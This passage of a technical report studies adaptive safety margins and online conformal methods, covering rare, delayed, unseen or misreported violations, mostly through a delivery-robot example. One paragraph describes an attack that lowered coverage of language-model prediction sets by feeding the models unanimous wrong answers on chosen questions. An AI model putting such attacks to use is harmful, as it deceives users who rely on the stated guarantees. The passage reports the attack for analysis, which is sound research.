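These methods receive feedback even when violations are rare, because every run earns some reward. But reward doesn't measure violations, so if the delivery robot earns more by squeezing past people, TOP may make it less pessimistic. Adding a penalty to the reward helps only partly, because with a penalty of 2 points per violation, a shortcut that saves 3 metres still looks like an improvement.

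Pessimism can also cover harms that the agent has never experienced. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) considers many possible models of the world. If it is 95% pessimistic, it collects models, starting with the most probable, until they account for 95% of its belief. It then chooses the action whose worst result across those models is best. This discourages it from trying new things. The designer sets the percentage, so a run of good results does not lower it.

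### Tightening on predicted trouble

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) describes a method that makes an agent more cautious when it predicts a change too large to adapt to safely. One network summarises current conditions, and another forecasts how they will change. The method divides the forecast change by a limit based on earlier changes from which the agent recovered with few violations. When the ratio exceeds 1, the method lowers the risk it allows in an action. A forecast change of 1.5 times the limit lowers the allowed risk half as much as a change of twice the limit. Past violations help set the limit, but the agent can become more cautious before a new violation occurs.

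Tomashevskiy tested the method on a simulated car merging into traffic whose density, speed and aggressiveness changed at random. The table gives the share of steps with violations after each change.

| | First 1,000 steps | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No added safety method | 6.9% | 7.0% |
| Stricter limits on actions | 5.1% | 3.1% |
| Stricter limits and an added penalty | 4.4% | 4.0% |

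These results don't show that the forecasts helped. Traffic conditions had a 50% chance of changing at every step, so both periods contained hundreds of further changes that no forecast could reliably anticipate. Tomashevskiy also did not test a filter with a fixed risk limit, which might have worked just as well. The paper doesn't report how well the car completed its task, so some of the safety may have come from driving too timidly.

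Li, Wang and colleagues train a driving agent with a safety filter that checks every action and corrects unsafe ones. A separate network predicts how often the filter will have to intervene. When the network predicts fewer interventions, training puts more weight on earning reward and less on imitating the filter's corrections and avoiding future ones. The filter stays just as strict, so a wrong prediction can make the agent rely on it more often but can't relax the limits it enforces.

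## Why can rare violations lower caution too early?

The basic rule lowers the safety margin after every step without a violation, even when no violation was possible. If the delivery robot spends a night on an empty pavement, its margin falls as fast as it would during a day of passing people safely.

Over n clean steps, the margin falls by nηε. A violation raises it by η(1 − ε), so the number of violations in a row needed to restore it is

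nε / (1 − ε)

With a 1% target, 10,000 clean steps (a little under three hours for the robot) take about 101 violations to undo. The step size η cancels out, so a designer can't reduce this number by choosing a different one. Clean steps in between lower the margin again, so the number grows when the violations are spread out:

| Share of steps with a violation | Steps needed to restore the margin | Violations during that time |
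|---|---|---|
| 100% | 101 | 101 |
| 50% | 204 | 102 |
| 10% | 1,111 | 111 |
| 2% | 10,000 | 200 |

The long-run guarantee allows a burst of violations after a quiet period. If the robot completes 10,000 steps without a violation, it can then have 101 violations in a row and still meet its 1% target.

With η = 0.2 metres, 10,000 clean steps lower the margin by 20 metres, from 1 metre to −19. The robot already makes no allowance for people at zero, so a negative margin doesn't change its behaviour, but the rule keeps lowering it. Control engineers call this *windup*. If the pavement then fills and the robot needs a margin of 1.5 metres, it has to commit 104 violations before the margin is that large again. Stopping the margin at zero reduces that to 8. It doesn't weaken the upper limit on violations, because the margin is never lower than it would be under the original rule. Even then, the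 margin reaches zero after 500 clean steps, or about eight minutes.

### What a clean record leaves unknown

Suppose violations are impossible at 2 metres or more, and the robot starts with a margin of 5 metres. Its first 1,500 steps will be free of violations whether the risk just below 2 metres is 1% or 50%, so the margin falls by 3 metres without any evidence about the risk at smaller distances.

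Below 2 metres, clean steps provide some evidence of safety, but mostly for the current margin and larger ones, since extra room shouldn't add risk. A clean step at 1.8 metres suggests that 1.8 metres is safe but is much weaker evidence about 1.7 metres, and the rule always moves to a smaller margin next. During an unbroken descent, the robot tries each new margin for only one second before lowering it again.

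A system must loosen its safety margin somewhat to learn from violations, because a margin large enough to prevent every violation gives no information about how much of it is necessary. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces this problem to Feldbaum's 1960 work on *dual control*. Feldbaum pointed out that a controller for an uncertain system has to act cautiously but also probe the system to learn about it.

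### When does the fall do harm?

In a heated building, the margin is usually meant to fall after a long spell without a cold hour. If the occupants accept a room that is slightly too cold 1% of the time, such a spell means the controller is wasting energy. It then lowers the margin until cold hours become more frequent, which does little harm. The same rule becomes dangerous when the target, the harm or the conditions are different.

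#### The target is higher than people can tolerate

The rule loosens until violations reach the target, so a target that is too high causes harm even in stable conditions. Operators may still be tempted to choose one, because with a target low enough for serious events, the margin shrinks very slowly. Suppose the operator of the delivery robot counts only collisions and accepts one per million steps. With η = 0.2 metres, a collision adds 20 centimetres to the margin and a clean step removes 0.2 micrometres. The margin needs 2.5 million clean steps, or 29 days of continuous driving, to fall by half a metre. A 1% target would cut this to about four minutes, but the rule would then loosen until the robot had 36 collisions an hour.

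#### One violation is already too many

In an average, later good behaviour offsets earlier harm. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. An algorithm can make any number of mistakes and still count as successful, as long as its average loss approaches that of the best alternative. The paper instead multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step. An agent with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per step has an excellent average, but only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps without one.

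If the first violation ends the run, the basic rule never tightens the safety margin. It only loosens it, because every step before the violation was clean.

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor, such as a human driver who can take over, what to do before it acts. The agent can reuse the answer later, because they assume that an action that was safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one. Even so, they prove that in the worst case an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn in a setting where mistakes are harmless, an algorithm exists whose total extra risk compared with the mentor and rate of questions both shrink to zero.

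*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that must also earn rewards. Such an agent becomes more independent as situations become familiar, regardless of how long it has gone without a violation. A night on an empty street would not make it less cautious in a crowd. The approach requires a mentor who is always available and good enough to be worth copying.

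#### Conditions change after a quiet period

In the earlier example, a school lets out and the pavement suddenly fills. If the street was quiet for the previous ten minutes, the robot's margin is zero when the children appear. Under the risks assumed in that example, its first three steps among them are certain to be violations.

One of the three X-15s, American rocket-powered research planes that together made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968, used a rule of this kind. Its adaptive controller, the MH-96, adjusted its own *gain*, the strength of its corrections. A higher gain gives more precise control, but too high a gain makes the aircraft oscillate. The controller raised the gain when it detected no signs of instability and lowered it when it did, so the gain was always near its limit. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, reports that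 pilots generally rated this plane as good as or better than the two with fixed gains.

The plane crashed on 15 November 1967, in the programme's only fatal accident. After an electrical disturbance, it drifted off course and entered a spin. The pilot recovered from the spin, but the controller began to oscillate and prevented recovery from the dive that followed. Dydek and colleagues had no flight recorder data, so they simulated the flight with an 80% loss of control effectiveness on one side. This reproduced the drift, the spin and the oscillation, but not the pilot's recovery from the spin. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same simulated failure. Dydek and colleagues conclude that the sudden change made the original controller's gains inadequate despite the adaptation. The crash is therefore evidence that such a rule can fail after an abrupt change, but not that the calm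 part of the flight had pushed the gain too high.

An opponent can also create the quiet period deliberately. Someone who knows the delivery robot's rule could leave it alone for three hours and then cause about a hundred violations in a row without pushing its average above 1%. Attackers can also choose targets so that severe local failures barely change the average. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports an example with language models and prediction sets meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. The attack showed the models unanimous wrong answers on a tenth of the questions. When attackers chose those questions without knowing the right answers, coverage on them fell by 36 to 40 percentage points, compared with 14 when the questions were chosen at random. Overall coverage changed by at most 4 points.

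#### The margin falls faster than evidence accumulates

The designer's choice of step size, η, sets how fast the margin falls, regardless of how much the system has learned. If the risk stays exactly on target throughout a descent, the chance that the margin falls by a distance d without a violation is about e^(−d/η), whatever the target is. For a fall of 0.5 metres, that is 8% with η = 0.2 metres but 61% with η = 1 metre. A large step size helps the robot recover quickly after a violation, but it also means that a short run of luck can remove most of the margin.

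### A controller that learns from near misses

Li (2025), in *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification*, argues that the basic rule is fundamentally flawed for controllers that work well. Good control makes violations rare, so the rule gets little corrective feedback and keeps lowering the margin. Li argues that this eventually leads to a cascade of violations with no reliable way to recover.

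Li's controller plans with two allowances. One covers prediction errors that it can anticipate, and the controller recalculates it every 50 steps by simulating the ten most dangerous disturbances it can find. The other is an adjustable safety margin for everything else, and its update has three additions to the basic rule:

- It reacts to near misses as well as violations. A near miss is a step on which the system stays within its limit but comes close to it. The larger the margin, the wider the zone that counts as close.
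- It raises the target by the share of near misses in the last 100 steps. Otherwise the controller would hold violations and near misses together at the target rate, and violations alone would be rarer than the operator allowed.
- It pulls the margin gently towards a fixed baseline.

In this report's notation, the update that Li describes is

m(t+1) = m(t) + η(w(t) − ε − b(t)) − γ(m(t) − m₀)

Here w is 1 after a violation or near miss and 0 otherwise, b is the recent share of near misses, m₀ is the baseline, and γ is the strength of the pull. The margin must also stay between zero and a fixed maximum.

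The paper's formula has the wrong sign in front of η, so a violation would lower the margin, contrary to the text. The proof of stability contains a second sign error that hides the first. Reversing the sign in the update fixes both. The proof also takes an assumption about violations and near misses combined and wrongly applies it to violations alone. It therefore requires that extra margin always reduce the probability of a violation, which is impossible where that probability is already zero.

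#### Do the near misses solve the problem?

On average, the raised target cancels the near misses:

P(violation) + P(near miss) − ε − P(near miss) = P(violation) − ε

In Li's notation, where δ is the target rate, this is P(violation) − δ. The basic rule has exactly the same average signal. The cancellation also holds for each near miss. With the delivery robot's step size, a near miss adds 20 centimetres to the margin, but it also raises the target for 100 steps, which removes 2 millimetres per step until the added 20 centimetres are gone.

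Near misses still have a temporary effect. If their share rises from 1% to 6% of steps, they add about 50 centimetres to the margin over the next 100 steps, and the addition lasts as long as the share stays that high. This helps when near misses become more common before violations do. Near misses are rare during a long quiet period, so the margin falls as it would under the basic rule.

Only the pull towards the baseline can stop that fall. Without violations, the margin settles ηε/γ below the baseline, where the pull balances the loosening. Li uses η = 0.05 and γ = 0.0001, so with a 1% target it settles 5 units below the baseline. The random disturbances in the paper's tests never exceed 0.35 units. Unless the baseline is very large, the margin would reach zero long before the pull could stop it.

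A stronger pull would work, but it would also move the violation rate away from its target. With γ = 0.01, the delivery robot's margin would never settle more than 20 centimetres below a 1-metre baseline. But in the crowd outside the school, where a 1.5-metre margin would keep violations at 1%, the pull would hold the margin at about 1.3 metres, and violations would occur on 2.5% of steps. A designer can avoid this by applying the pull only when the margin is below the baseline.

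#### What the converter tests measured

Li tested the method on a simulated power converter for 110,000 steps. Across five periods, the disturbances ranged from half to two and a half times their normal size, and the controller's model of the converter was off by up to 5%. The method met its limit almost exactly as often as required at every target tested, and at a lower average cost than two other methods. With a 1% violation target, it stayed close to 99% compliance in all five periods. Capone and colleagues' method fell to 85% when the disturbances changed, which is unsurprising because it stops adjusting its gap after it finishes learning.

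These tests don't show that the method solves the problem of rare violations, because violations were not rare. The targets ranged from 1% to 40%, and even 1% amounts to 1,100 violations in a run. The tests also left out the basic rule, so they don't show that it would have failed. And since the other allowance adapts to disturbances without violations, it may account for much of the method's success.

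### Older remedies for drift

Adaptive controllers have had a similar problem for decades. They estimate unknown properties of a system while controlling it, and the estimates can drift when the incoming signals carry too little information. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes two standard remedies. *Sigma-modification* adds a term to the update that keeps pulling the estimates back, much like Li's baseline. A *dead zone* suspends updates whenever the error is below a threshold. *Experimental Flight Testing of an Adaptive Autopilot with Parameter Drift Mitigation* (2023) reports tests of three dead-zone versions on a small drone. Dead zones reduced the drift and the resulting oscillations with little effect on how well the drone followed its route, and the simplest version worked best.

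A safety margin could have a dead zone too. The delivery robot could update its margin only when someone is close enough for a violation to be possible, so a night on an empty pavement would leave the margin unchanged. The 1% target would then apply only to steps near people, which is probably closer to what the operator cares about. But a day of easy encounters would still lower the margin before a difficult encounter.

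### Does the basic rule recover without help?

Li's claim that the basic rule has no reliable way to recover is too strong. The rule receives little signal only while violations are rarer than the target. As the margin falls towards the level where the risk is 1%, violations become more frequent and the fall slows. If the margin falls too low, violations raise it again. The long-run bounds from Gibbs and Candès and from Lekeufack and colleagues also cover long quiet periods followed by sudden changes, though for robots they hold only if some setting is cautious enough to be safe.

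Recovery can also be quick. *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to hourly scores of AI agents. After a new version of the agent Windsurf came out, the prediction intervals widened by 35% within 6 hours, then narrowed again over the next 48. Fixed-width intervals missed more often after the release. In stable periods, the adaptive intervals were 8% wider than the fixed ones.

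Raising caution after violations works well for forecasting an agent's score because a missed forecast harms nobody. A robot recovers by the same mechanism, but only after coming too close to people, and the guarantee limits how many violations occur, not how serious they are. It therefore matters more whether people can accept those violations than whether the rule recovers. Recovery also depends on the system recording violations when they happen.

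### Can graded signals replace rare violations?

A measured distance contains more information than a record of whether a violation occurred. If the limit is half a metre, a robot that passes someone at 51 centimetres and one that passes at 5 metres both avoid a violation, although the first came close to one. A safety margin adjusted using graded signals, such as distance, can respond to that difference.

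Caution can also fall too quickly in quiet periods if each adjustment is proportional to the distance from a safety target. In their pedestrian experiment, Lekeufack and colleagues adjusted the weight on keeping away from people in proportion to the difference between the nearest person's distance and a 2-metre target. Someone half a metre away is 1.5 metres too close, but if the nearest person is 20 metres away, the surplus is 18 metres, so one step at that distance cancels the added caution from twelve steps at half a metre. Capping the surplus would prevent this, for example by treating every distance above 3 metres as 3 metres.

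*Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series* uses a graded signal to adjust prediction sets. After each outcome, it adds a term to the basic update that depends on the gap between the latest error and the cut-off. The term grows with the gap at first but shrinks when the gap is very large, so one extreme outcome can't move the cut-off far. On share prices, electricity demand and temperatures, the method gave narrower sets than competing methods while keeping coverage near the target. The method keeps the yes-or-no signal because replacing it completely would bias the average miss rate.

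But the graded term also acts on clean steps, where it speeds up loosening. With the paper's example S-shaped curve, the term can reach about 0.22 in either direction, before multiplying by the step size. The basic rule subtracts only the target rate on a clean step. Adding the graded term can therefore make the margin fall about three times as fast with a 10% target, and about 23 times as fast with a 1% target. When violations are rare, a designer could use the graded term only for tightening and accept wider sets.

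Near misses are most useful when they have their own target. Suppose the operator wants at most one collision per million steps, and 1 in 1,000 passes within half a metre ends in a collision. Limiting these close passes to 1 step in 1,000 should then meet the goal. The margin would receive feedback several times an hour instead of once every 278 hours of driving. In Li's method, the raised target removes the extra caution that counting near misses adds, but for serious harms that caution is the reason to count them.

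Adjusting caution by near misses depends on a stable ratio of near misses to violations. If ice makes it harder to stop, 1 in 50 close passes might end in a collision. The robot would then have 20 collisions per million steps while its rate of close passes stayed on target. It could detect the changed ratio only from collisions, so the original problem remains, though it is smaller. Some collisions also happen without earlier near misses, such as when a child runs out from behind a parked van.

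A proof can link forecast misses to clearance violations more firmly than an observed ratio can. Guo, Ni and colleagues derive a limit on clearance violations from forecast misses, and this limit also holds on ice if the robot's certified plans allow for the longer stopping distance.

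## What if violations go unseen, arrive late or are misreported?

The basic rule reacts only to recorded violations, so its guarantee covers only those. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors detect a share q of its violations, and each violation they miss counts as a clean step. If the true violation rate is r, the recorded rate is qr. The margin stops drifting when the recorded rate equals the target, which means qr = ε, or

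r = ε / q

With a 1% target and a *detection share* q of 25%, the robot's actual violation rate settles at 4% of steps, while the rate in its log matches the 1% target.

A drop in detection also shrinks a margin that was right, so the robot passes closer to people while detecting them less reliably. In the crowd outside the school, a margin of 1.5 metres kept the risk at 1%. If dirt covers part of a sensor and q falls from 100% to 25%, the recorded rate drops to 0.25%, and the margin starts to shrink by 1.5 millimetres per step. It settles at about 1.2 metres, where the true rate is 4%.

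If q is below ε, the margin falls to its floor however often violations occur, because even a violation on every step would produce a recorded rate of only q. This happens when sensors miss more than 99 in 100 violations with a 1% target, or more than 90 in 100 with a 10% target.

### False reports

Sensors can also report violations that never happened, for instance when a swinging shop sign registers as a person. Let f be the share of steps without a real violation on which this occurs. The recorded rate is then qr + f(1 − r), and setting it equal to ε gives

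r = (ε − f) / (q − f)

With a 1% target, the true violation rate settles at these values:

| | No false reports | f = 0.5% | f = 0.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 100% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| q = 50% | 2% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| q = 25% | 4% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| q = 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% |

If f is above ε, even a perfectly safe robot records more violations than its target allows, and its margin keeps growing until the robot can no longer go anywhere.

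Missed violations and false reports can cancel out. With q = 25% and f = 0.76%, the true violation rate is 1%, although three in four increases in the margin are responses to false reports. This balance lasts only while both error rates stay the same. If a software update removes the false reports and changes nothing else, the true violation rate rises to 4%.

### Outcomes that caution hides

Tightening a safety margin can reduce the number of outcomes that anyone can observe. A lender that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Similarly, when a filter blocks a request to an AI model, nobody finds out whether the answer would have done harm.

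A rule that counts refusals as steps without a violation can loosen when it should tighten. Suppose a lender has a target default rate of 4% and receives 100 applications. It grants 60 loans, and 3 of them default. The lender should tighten because 5% of the loans defaulted, but the rule would loosen because 3 defaults are only 3% of the applications. If the lender became stricter and granted only 10 loans in 100 applications, the same rule would allow 4 defaults among those 10.

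Leaving refusals out of the count fixes this, but the lender then gets no evidence when it is too strict. A lender that refuses everyone sees no outcomes, so its margin never moves. To find out whether its refusals are necessary, it has to grant some loans it would normally refuse, preferably chosen at random. The operator of a filter can have people review a sample of blocked requests, although the text of a request doesn't always show what the sender would have done with the answer.

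A lender's defaults at least appear in its accounts eventually, while a filter's log lists the harmful requests that got through as harmless.

### An unknown outcome is not a clean one

A system can often detect when it had no view of the outcome because something blocked the camera or no reviewer looked. It can then leave the margin unchanged instead of counting the step as clean. If the robot has a clear view on a random quarter of its steps and skips the update on the rest, its true violation rate settles at 1%. Counting the other steps as clean would lead to a rate of 4%. The only drawback of skipping is that the robot learns a quarter as fast.

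Skipping doesn't help with violations that the sensors miss without any sign of a problem, because the robot can't tell those steps from clean ones. It also fails when the view is better in some situations than in others. Suppose the robot spends half its time in crowds, where people block the camera and the robot learns the outcome of only 10% of its steps. It spends the other half on quiet streets, where it learns the outcome of 50% and commits no violations. Only one in six observed steps comes from a crowd, so the rule settles when 6% of crowded steps are violations, which is 3% of all steps.

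*Inverse probability weighting* corrects for this. If the robot had a probability p(t) of observing step t and did observe it, the update is

m(t+1) = m(t) + (η / p(t)) × (v(t) − ε)

The margin stays the same on unobserved steps. An observed step in a crowd now moves the margin ten times as far as usual, and an observed step on a quiet street moves it twice as far. On average, each step affects the margin as much as it would if every step were observed, and violations return to 1% of all steps.

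Hou, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Online Conformal Probabilistic Numerics via Adaptive Edge-Cloud Offloading*, give a bound for prediction sets under this rule. The expected miss rate differs from the target by at most

(range of possible errors / η + 1 / p_min) / T

where p_min is the lowest probability of observation. For errors between 0 and 2 metres and η = 0.2 metres, that is a difference of up to 11 misses with full observation and 110 if p_min is 1%. The bound applies to the average over all the ways the observations could have fallen, so a single run can do worse.

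Rare observations also make the margin jump. At p = 1%, one observed violation would add 19.8 metres to the robot's margin, and one observed clean step would remove 20 centimetres. A smaller η reduces these jumps but increases the first term of the bound.

*Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) tests a version that also uses prior assumptions about the size of the errors. The task was locating a device in one of three buildings from the strength of wireless signals. The training data had 1,000 samples from the first building, 2,000 from the second and 8,000 from the third. Because the model was probably least accurate in the first building, the method received feedback on 50% of predictions there, compared with 30% in the second and 10% in the third. Over 2,400 predictions, its miss rate converged to the 10% target. A competing method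 that used the same weights but had no long-run guarantee ended with a miss rate above the target. The researchers set the feedback probabilities, so the weights were exactly right.

A system can also choose its own checks. In the setting that Hou and colleagues study, a small local computer quickly finds an approximate solution to a set of equations, then decides whether to send the problem to a data centre for the exact one. It is more likely to send the problem when its range of plausible solutions is wide. The weights correct for this uneven checking as long as the probability of sending a problem never reaches zero, because no weight can make up for a kind of case that is never checked.

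### Reports that arrive late

An outcome is also unknown while it is pending. A loan granted this morning can't have defaulted by this afternoon, so a lender that counts every new loan as clean will loosen its standards whenever it lends more.

Suppose the delivery robot depends on a reviewer who watches its video, and the report on each step first affects the margin 60 steps later. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a rule that in effect keeps 60 separate margins and uses them in turn. Steps 1, 61 and 121 share one margin, steps 2, 62 and 122 share the next, and so on. By the time a margin is used again, the report on its last step has arrived, so each margin follows the basic rule without delay.

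The long-run guarantee therefore still holds, but the possible excess of violations is 60 times as large. In the earlier example, where violations are impossible at 2 metres or more, the robot could start with 6 violations in a row. With the delay, it could commit 360, which takes six minutes.

The alternative is to keep a single margin and apply each report when it arrives. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (Wang and Simeone, 2026) gives a bound for this version in which the delay adds to the possible excess instead of multiplying it. The robot could commit 65 violations before its margin passed 2 metres. By then, 59 more reports would still be on their way, and they would raise the margin to nearly 14 metres. Bringing it back to 2 metres would take more than an hour and a half of clean steps.

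#### How much does a delay matter?

El Halabi and Brandt simulated forecasts with delays of 1 to 40 steps. After a sudden change, coverage generally fell further with longer delays, but it didn't always take longer to recover. When the average error jumped by four standard deviations, recovery took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40. They picked the step size for each delay after comparing the results, and the longest delays got larger steps. An operator would have to choose the step size in advance.

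The effect of a delay also depends on how long conditions last. In simulations where each error resembled the previous one, El Halabi and Brandt divided the delay by the time over which errors stayed similar. This ratio left 79% less of the scatter in performance unexplained than the delay alone did. Large steps worked best when reports arrived well within that time. Once the delay exceeded it, the best step size fell sharply because the reports described conditions that had passed. When errors were independent, the delay made no difference.

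#### Following only some of the cases

Waiting for outcomes can also take staff or storage. A hospital, for example, may be able to follow only a few patients at a time to check its predictions. Wang and Simeone's method randomly selects which new cases to follow and for how long. It stops following a case when its time runs out, and weights each outcome it receives by the inverse of the probability of waiting long enough to observe it.

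If the longest delay is d and the system has capacity to follow K cases at once, the gap between the risk and its target shrinks at least as fast as (d/T)^(K/(K+1)). For K = 1, this rate is the square root of d/T. The rate improves quickly with K, and a capacity proportional to the logarithm of T/d is enough to match the rate with unlimited capacity.

Wang and Simeone tested the random method on a model that marks tumours in medical images, with a target of missing 10% of the tumour area. Outcomes arrived 32 images later on average. A simpler method that always followed the latest K cases reached the target only when K was at least 8. With K = 1, it missed nearly all of the tumour area throughout, because outcomes hardly ever arrived before it moved on to the next case. The random method moved towards the target even with K = 1, and did so faster with larger K.

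### Misses that hide the right answer

Some systems can always detect when a prediction set misses the right answer, but observe that answer only when the set contains it. For example, when an online form suggests a list of possible addresses, a user clicks on their address if it is listed and leaves if it isn't.

The basic rule can handle this, since it needs only the hit or miss. Methods such as DtACI have trouble because they also need to know how large a margin would have been enough. After a hit, the form can check every possible list length against the right address, but a miss shows only that every shorter list would have missed too.

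Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, use both kinds of information. Their method keeps a score for each of a fixed number of candidate margins and picks one at random, favouring those with high scores. After a hit, it updates all the scores. After a miss, it scores the margins that certainly missed and gives the larger ones an assumed score at least as good, which shifts it towards larger sets.

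Yang and colleagues prove that the miss rate approaches its target or stays below it, even if an opponent chooses each case after seeing the earlier predictions. With 200 candidates and 50,000 steps, however, one term of the bound alone allows the miss rate to exceed its target by more than 30 percentage points. But in an image classification test of that size with a 15% target, the miss rate approached the target even though the scoring of the images changed during the test. An earlier method designed for stable data missed less and less often instead of returning to the target. The method from Bastani and colleagues, which saw every right answer, produced the smallest sets. In a test on aircraft noise, Yang and colleagues found their own method too cautious, with larger sets and fewer misses than the target allowed. Hidden answers therefore mainly made the sets larger in these tests.

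### Correcting wrong reports

Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, study reports that noise, faulty equipment or an attacker may have reversed. Their analysis allows any pattern of errors. Its main point follows from the equation for the violation rate, because the number of recorded violations is the true number, minus those missed, plus the false reports:

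V/T = ε + (missed − false)/T + (m(T+1) − m(1))/(ηT)

The rule is therefore biased whenever one kind of error outnumbers the other, which can happen even if every report is equally likely to be wrong. With a 10% target, there are about nine hits for every miss, so there are nine times as many chances to misreport a hit as a miss than the reverse. If 5% of reports are wrong, the formula for r gives a true miss rate of 5.6%. If 10% are wrong, it gives zero, and above that the margin grows without limit. In a test on images from 100 categories, the sets grew as the share of wrong reports rose.

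The first remedy is to ignore reports that can't be true. Once the margin is larger than the largest possible error, the set contains every outcome, so a reported miss must be false. The method counts it as a hit instead, and the margin shrinks. This prevents unlimited growth without requiring knowledge of how often reports are wrong. But any imbalance between missed and false reports at ordinary margins still biases the result.

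The second remedy also corrects the remaining reports. In terms of q and f, it replaces v in the basic rule with

(report − f) / (q − f)

where the report is 1 or 0. On average, this equals 1 when there was a violation and 0 when there wasn't. For a robot with q = 25% and f = 0.5%, a reported violation counts as about 4.06 violations, and the absence of a report counts as −0.02. The closer q is to f, the less information each report contains and the larger the swings.

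Wang and colleagues assume that reported hits and reported misses are equally likely to be wrong, and they estimate that error rate with probes. On some steps the method returns the set of all outcomes, so any reported miss is false, and on others it returns the empty set, so any reported hit is false. It mixes the two so that the probes themselves meet the target rate. If faults tend to persist, as with a stuck sensor, the method instead probes once at the start of each block of steps and assumes the result holds for the rest of the block. In the image test, the ordinary rule was far too cautious, while both remedies came close to the 90% coverage target with much smaller sets.

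A robot can safely use this procedure to measure f but not q. It can measure f by staying well away from everyone and counting the violations its sensors still report. Measuring q would take real violations, so engineers would have to stage them, for example with dummies.

### Why a cap makes the rule forget

A cap seems a simpler way to keep the margin from growing without limit, but a violation that occurs when the margin is already at its cap has no effect on the margin. For the long-run average, that violation might as well have gone undetected. Li's controller has a maximum margin, and Peng and colleagues capped the penalty they used to train language models.

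Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback*, describe this problem for systems that choose which options to try. One of their examples is a ride-sharing platform that decides which drivers to notify about a request. Notifying more drivers makes a match more likely but bothers more people. The platform raises a penalty on failure after each request without a match and lowers it after each success. Standard methods cap this kind of penalty.

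Suppose the platform aims to match 90% of requests, and a network outage cuts off the drivers it would normally choose. The penalty soon reaches its cap. If the platform's records still show those drivers as the best choice, it keeps notifying them, and further failures don't raise the penalty. The outage ends after 1,000 failed requests, and the penalty falls as if there had been only a few. If the platform then matches exactly 90% of the next 9,000 requests, it has failed on 1,900 of 10,000, or 19% instead of 10%. The rule doesn't record failures that occur while the penalty is at its cap, so the platform never makes up the difference.

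Gollapudi and colleagues leave the penalty uncapped and change the action instead. When the penalty passes a limit, the platform notifies every driver, and they assume this always produces a match. The penalty then falls because requests succeed, and the sum behind the long-run guarantee stays intact. In their experiment, an algorithm with a capped penalty permanently failed to track its target after conditions changed.

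If the outage cuts off every driver, the assumption fails and the penalty keeps rising. Afterwards, the platform would have to notify everyone for about 9,000 requests to bring the average back to 90%, which would not help the people left without a ride. When a robot near people reaches the limit, it should do something other than keep more distance, such as stop and call an operator, because reaching the limit suggests that the margin no longer controls the risk.

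### What if the assumed probability is wrong?

Several of these remedies depend on a probability that somebody has to know or estimate.

| Remedy | What it needs | If that is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Skip unknown outcomes | Observed steps that represent the rest | Too many violations where the view is poor |
| Weight by inverse probability | The chance of observing each step | Some situations count too much, others too little |
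| Scale up detected violations | The detection share, q | The true rate misses the target in proportion |
| Follow a limited number of cases | The pattern of delays, or just the longest one | Lost outcomes bias the rule |
| Ignore impossible reports | A margin at which the outcome is certain | The rule discards real violations |
| Correct wrong reports | The current error rate | A bias remains |

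With inverse weighting, an error in the assumed observation rate does little harm if it is the same everywhere. If the robot believes it observes 20% of its steps but really observes 10%, every update is half as large as intended, which only changes the step size. Errors are dangerous when they differ between situations, or between violations and other steps. Suppose reviewers learn the outcome of half the harmless steps but only a tenth of the violations, perhaps because the people involved walk away upset and don't answer questions. If the rule weights both kinds equally, the true violation rate settles at 4.8% instead of 1%.

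An error in q has a direct effect. If the rule counts each detected violation as 1/q violations, the true rate settles at

ε × (assumed q) / (real q)

If q is assumed to be 25% but is really 10%, violations occur on 2.5% of steps. The correction still helps, since the rate would be 10% without it, but the log again shows nothing wrong.

Wang and Simeone measured the effect of a wrong assumption about delays. In an image classification test with a 2% risk target and room to follow four cases, they used a version of their method designed for independent delays. The risk stayed close to the target when slow periods were short, but approached twice the target when they lasted much longer. A version that assumed only a maximum delay kept the risk close to the target in every setting, but its prediction sets were larger.

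### Audits when nobody checks the decisions

Random audits avoid the problem of an unknown probability because the operator chooses how often to audit. The operator can also use them to estimate q, by checking what fraction of the violations found in audits also appeared in the ordinary reports. But the estimate is rough when violations are rare. If the robot commits violations on 1% of steps and the operator audits 5% of the steps in a ten-hour day, the audits find about 18 violations. If the sensors had reported 4 of them, the 95% confidence interval for q would run from 6% to 48%.

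*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) considers a harder setting, in which nobody ever checks the decisions the system makes itself. On each round, the system either returns a prediction set and learns nothing, or passes the case to a person or a stronger model and learns the right answer. A filter that handles most requests alone and passes a few to a human reviewer works this way.

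The method chooses among a fixed list of margins between 0 and 1. At 0, the set contains only the most likely answer, and at 1 it contains every answer. On a random share of rounds, the method requests an audit. It can then work out how each margin on the list would have done, including those it has never used:

1. A margin whose set would have missed the right answer earns 0.
2. A margin m whose set would have contained it earns 1 − m(1 − β), so smaller sets earn more.
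3. The method weights these results by the inverse of the audit probability and adds them up over time.
4. On the other rounds, it picks a margin at random, strongly favouring those with high totals.

The operator chooses β, between 0 and 1. A higher value favours larger sets, because it reduces the reward for making them small.

For T rounds, Skalse and colleagues set the audit share to T^(−1/3). They prove that the expected coverage is at least β minus a shortfall of

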